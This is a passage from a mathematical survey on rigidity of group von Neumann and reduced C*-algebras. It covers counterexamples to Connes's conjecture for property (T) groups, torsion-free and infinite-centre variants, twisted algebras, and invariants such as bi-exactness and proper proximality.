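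Zhou lists virtual W*-superrigidity among the recent positive results. This form of rigidity assumes much less than an isomorphism of the algebras. Donvil and Vaes (2025) call two II₁ factors virtually isomorphic if there is a nonzero bimodule over them that has finite von Neumann dimension on both sides. They constructed groups G such that any group H with L(H) virtually isomorphic to L(G) is commensurable with G, up to finite normal subgroups. Λ does not have this property, because L(Γ₀) is isomorphic to L(Λ) but Γ₀ is not commensurable with Λ.

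### Reduced C*-algebras

The reduced C\*-algebra C\*ᵣ(G) is the closure of the group algebra in the operator norm, while L(G) is its weak closure. C\*ᵣ(G) is smaller than L(G) when G is infinite, but it can retain more information about G. For an abelian group, C\*ᵣ(G) consists of the continuous functions on the dual, and L(G) consists of the bounded measurable ones. Z and Z² have different reduced C\*-algebras because their duals, the circle and the torus, are not homeomorphic.

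A group G is C\*-superrigid if every group H with C\*ᵣ(H) ≅ C\*ᵣ(G) is isomorphic to G. ICC groups with property (T) are not all W\*-superrigid, and they are not all C\*-superrigid either. OpenAI and Zhou state their theorems only for von Neumann algebras, but their constructions prove both claims.

The Fourier transform identifies C\*ᵣ(A ⋊ K) with the norm-closed algebra generated by the continuous functions on Â and the unitaries v_k. A measure-preserving homeomorphism that respects the actions of K therefore gives an isomorphism of reduced C\*-algebras. OpenAI's map Φ is such a homeomorphism, and so is Zhou's quadratic shear F. Hence

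C\*ᵣ(Λ) ≅ C\*ᵣ(Γ₀) and C\*ᵣ(G₁) ≅ C\*ᵣ(G₂).

The topology on X × Y is the same for every carry law, so all the Γₙ have this reduced C\*-algebra too.

For each of the additions on X × Y, the finite linear combinations of characters are exactly the functions that depend on finitely many bits. Φ preserves this set of functions, so it gives an isomorphism between the group algebras of Λ and Γ₀, which consist of finite sums with complex coefficients, without taking limits. But the coefficients (1 + i)/2 and (1 − i)/2 in the earlier formula for ε_x are not integers, so this isomorphism does not restrict to one between the group rings with integer coefficients.

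Curda and colleagues warn that one cannot expect to lift a failure of rigidity from von Neumann algebras to C\*-algebras. Anthropic's pair illustrates the difficulty, because the functions Ψ_g on the torus have jumps, and no continuous functions can replace them. A continuous function of absolute value 1 on the four-dimensional torus has four winding numbers, one for each coordinate. If the Ψ_g were continuous, they would have winding numbers n(g) in Z⁴, and the equation they satisfy would give

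n(g) + g n(h) − n(gh) = τ(g, h).

One could then use the vectors n(g) to correct the chosen maps in S_τ so that they form a copy of Sp₄(Z), which is impossible because S_τ does not split. The argument excludes only isomorphisms that fix the continuous functions on the torus and multiply the unitaries for Sp₄(Z) by functions, so C\*ᵣ(S₀) and C\*ᵣ(S_τ) could still be isomorphic in some other way.

Some groups are C\*-superrigid but not W\*-superrigid. Curda and colleagues credit the first non-amenable examples to a 2026 preprint by Ariza Mejía, Chifan and Fernández Quero.

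Free groups show a similar difference between the two algebras. Pimsner and Voiculescu proved in 1982 that the reduced C\*-algebra of a free group determines its rank. The corresponding question for von Neumann algebras was a famous open problem. Curda and colleagues list an OpenAI preprint of 23 September 2026, *An isomorphism of the free group factors*, whose title indicates that free groups of different ranks can have the same factor.

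### Torsion-free groups

The groups of OpenAI and Zhou have many elements of finite order, and their isomorphisms depend on these elements. Torsion-free groups were expected to be more rigid for an algebraic reason. Kaplansky conjectured that the only invertible elements of a torsion-free group's algebra are nonzero multiples of group elements, which would imply that the group algebra determines the group. Gardam disproved this unit conjecture, but according to Curda and colleagues, the group in his disproof is still C\*-superrigid.

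Curda and colleagues proved that the free group on infinitely many generators is not C\*-superrigid, making it the first nontrivial torsion-free group known to fail this property. Uncountably many non-isomorphic groups have the same reduced C\*-algebra as this group. The proof uses acyclic groups, whose homology is that of a point. If A is a torsion-free, amenable, acyclic group and H is a free product of infinitely many nontrivial countable groups, then the free product of A and H has the same reduced C\*-algebra as H. One can choose A so that the free product is not isomorphic to H. These groups are not finitely generated, so they lack property (T).

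Connes's conjecture also fails for torsion-free groups. This follows from the construction of S₀ and S_τ, although Anthropic's paper does not cover the torsion-free case. Let N be the group of matrices in Sp₄(Z) that are congruent to I modulo 3. It has index 51,840 in Sp₄(Z). Let T₀ and T_τ be the subgroups of S₀ and S_τ that consist of the maps x ↦ gx + b with g in N.

- Both groups are torsion-free. If such a map has finite order, then so does g, and Minkowski's lemma gives g = I. The map is then a translation of finite order, which must be the identity.
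- Both groups have property (T), because they have finite index in S₀ and S_τ. They are also ICC, because an element with finitely many conjugates in a finite-index subgroup has finitely many in the whole group.
- The functions Ψ_g with g in N give L(T₀) ≅ L(T_τ).

It remains to show that the groups are not isomorphic. Z⁴ is the largest amenable normal subgroup of each, so an isomorphism would give a copy of N inside T_τ, made up of maps x ↦ gx + c(g). The earlier proof used −I, which does not belong to N. But the theorem of Margulis that Anthropic's paper uses also applies to N, and it shows that the maps in the copy have a common fixed point v in R⁴. Therefore

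c(g) = v − gv.

All the c(g) have coordinates in ½Z. Applying this to I + 3E₁₃, I + 3E₃₁, I + 3E₂₄ and I + 3E₄₂ shows that m = 6v has integer coordinates. By the definition of T_τ, 2c(g) is congruent to W(g) modulo 2, and so is 6c(g) = m − gm. Thus

W(g) ≡ m + gm modulo 2

for every g in N. Both sides depend only on g modulo 2, and N maps onto Sp₄(F₂) because 2 and 3 have no common factor. The congruence would therefore hold for all of Sp₄(Z), which the count of zeros ruled out.

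The winding-number argument also applies to T₀ and T_τ, so this pair is not an obvious counterexample to C\*-superrigidity. The constructions above leave open whether a torsion-free ICC group with property (T) can fail to be C\*-superrigid.

### Infinite centres and twisted algebras

Connes's conjecture has analogues for groups with an infinite centre. _W*-superrigidity for property (T) groups with infinite center_ gives the first W*-superrigid group with property (T) and an infinite centre, and that result still holds. But not all groups with these two properties are W*-superrigid. The universal cover of Sp₄(R) has property (T), and the kernel of its covering map onto Sp₄(R) is infinite cyclic and central. Let P be the preimage in this cover of a torsion-free lattice in Sp₄(R). P is torsion-free and has property (T) and an infinite centre. The groups Λ × P and Γ₀ × P therefore have property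 (T) and infinite centres. They have the same von Neumann algebra, but they are not isomorphic, because only Γ₀ × P has elements of order 4.

The algebra of a group with a nontrivial centre breaks up into twisted group algebras. Chakraborty and Flores (2026), in *Connes-embeddability and twisted group von Neumann algebras*, define the twisted algebra L_ω(G) by unitaries u_g with

u_g u_h = ω(g, h) u_{gh},

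where the ω(g, h) are complex numbers of absolute value 1. If A is a central subgroup of a larger group with quotient G, each character of A turns the correction terms of the extension into such numbers. The algebra of the larger group is then a sum, or a continuous version of one, of the corresponding twisted algebras of G.

It is false that L_ω(G) determines G for every ICC group G with property (T) and every ω, since Λ and Γ₀ are a counterexample when all the ω(g, h) equal 1. Rigidity can still hold for the twisted factors of particular groups. The work on groups with infinite centre also extends the superrigidity theorem for wreath-like products to twisted factors.

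For SLₙ(Z) with n ≥ 3, Chakraborty and Flores show that every ω comes from the finite quotient SLₙ(Z/4Z), up to multiplying the unitaries u_g by numbers of absolute value 1. Each of these groups therefore has only finitely many essentially different twisted algebras. Chakraborty and Flores use this to embed the twisted algebras in an ultrapower of the hyperfinite factor, but do not address whether the algebras determine the group.

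### Properties that the algebra still determines

Two groups with the same von Neumann algebra must share many properties even if they are not isomorphic, including property (T), amenability and the Cowling–Haagerup constant. Another is bi-exactness, which all hyperbolic groups satisfy, as Chifan, Toyosawa and Yang (2026) recall in *Relative Biexactness for Relative Hyperbolic Groups and Some Applications*. Ozawa proved that the algebra of a bi-exact group is solid, which implies that the elements of the group that commute with a given infinite subgroup form an amenable group.

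Λ is not bi-exact. The matrices in K that are congruent to I modulo 2 form a group that commutes with the infinite group D, and this group is not amenable because it contains a non-abelian free group. So no hyperbolic group has the same factor as Λ and the Γₙ. The groups of Zhou and Anthropic are not bi-exact either. In S₀ and S_τ, for example, the translations along the first coordinate axis commute with a copy of a finite-index subgroup of SL₂(Z) that acts on the second and fourth coordinates. The counterexamples therefore do not settle Connes's conjecture for hyperbolic groups with property (T), such as torsion-free lattices with compact quotient in Sp(2,1).

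Proper proximality also depends only on a group's von Neumann algebra, as Ishan, Peterson and Ruth proved. Boutonnet, Ioana and Peterson introduced the property to study the algebras of groups such as SL_d(Z), which is properly proximal for d ≥ 3. *An ICC group with property (T) that is not properly proximal* (2026) constructs ICC subgroups of SL₇(Q) that have property (T) but are not properly proximal. So none of these subgroups has the same von Neumann algebra as SL_d(Z) for any d ≥ 3.
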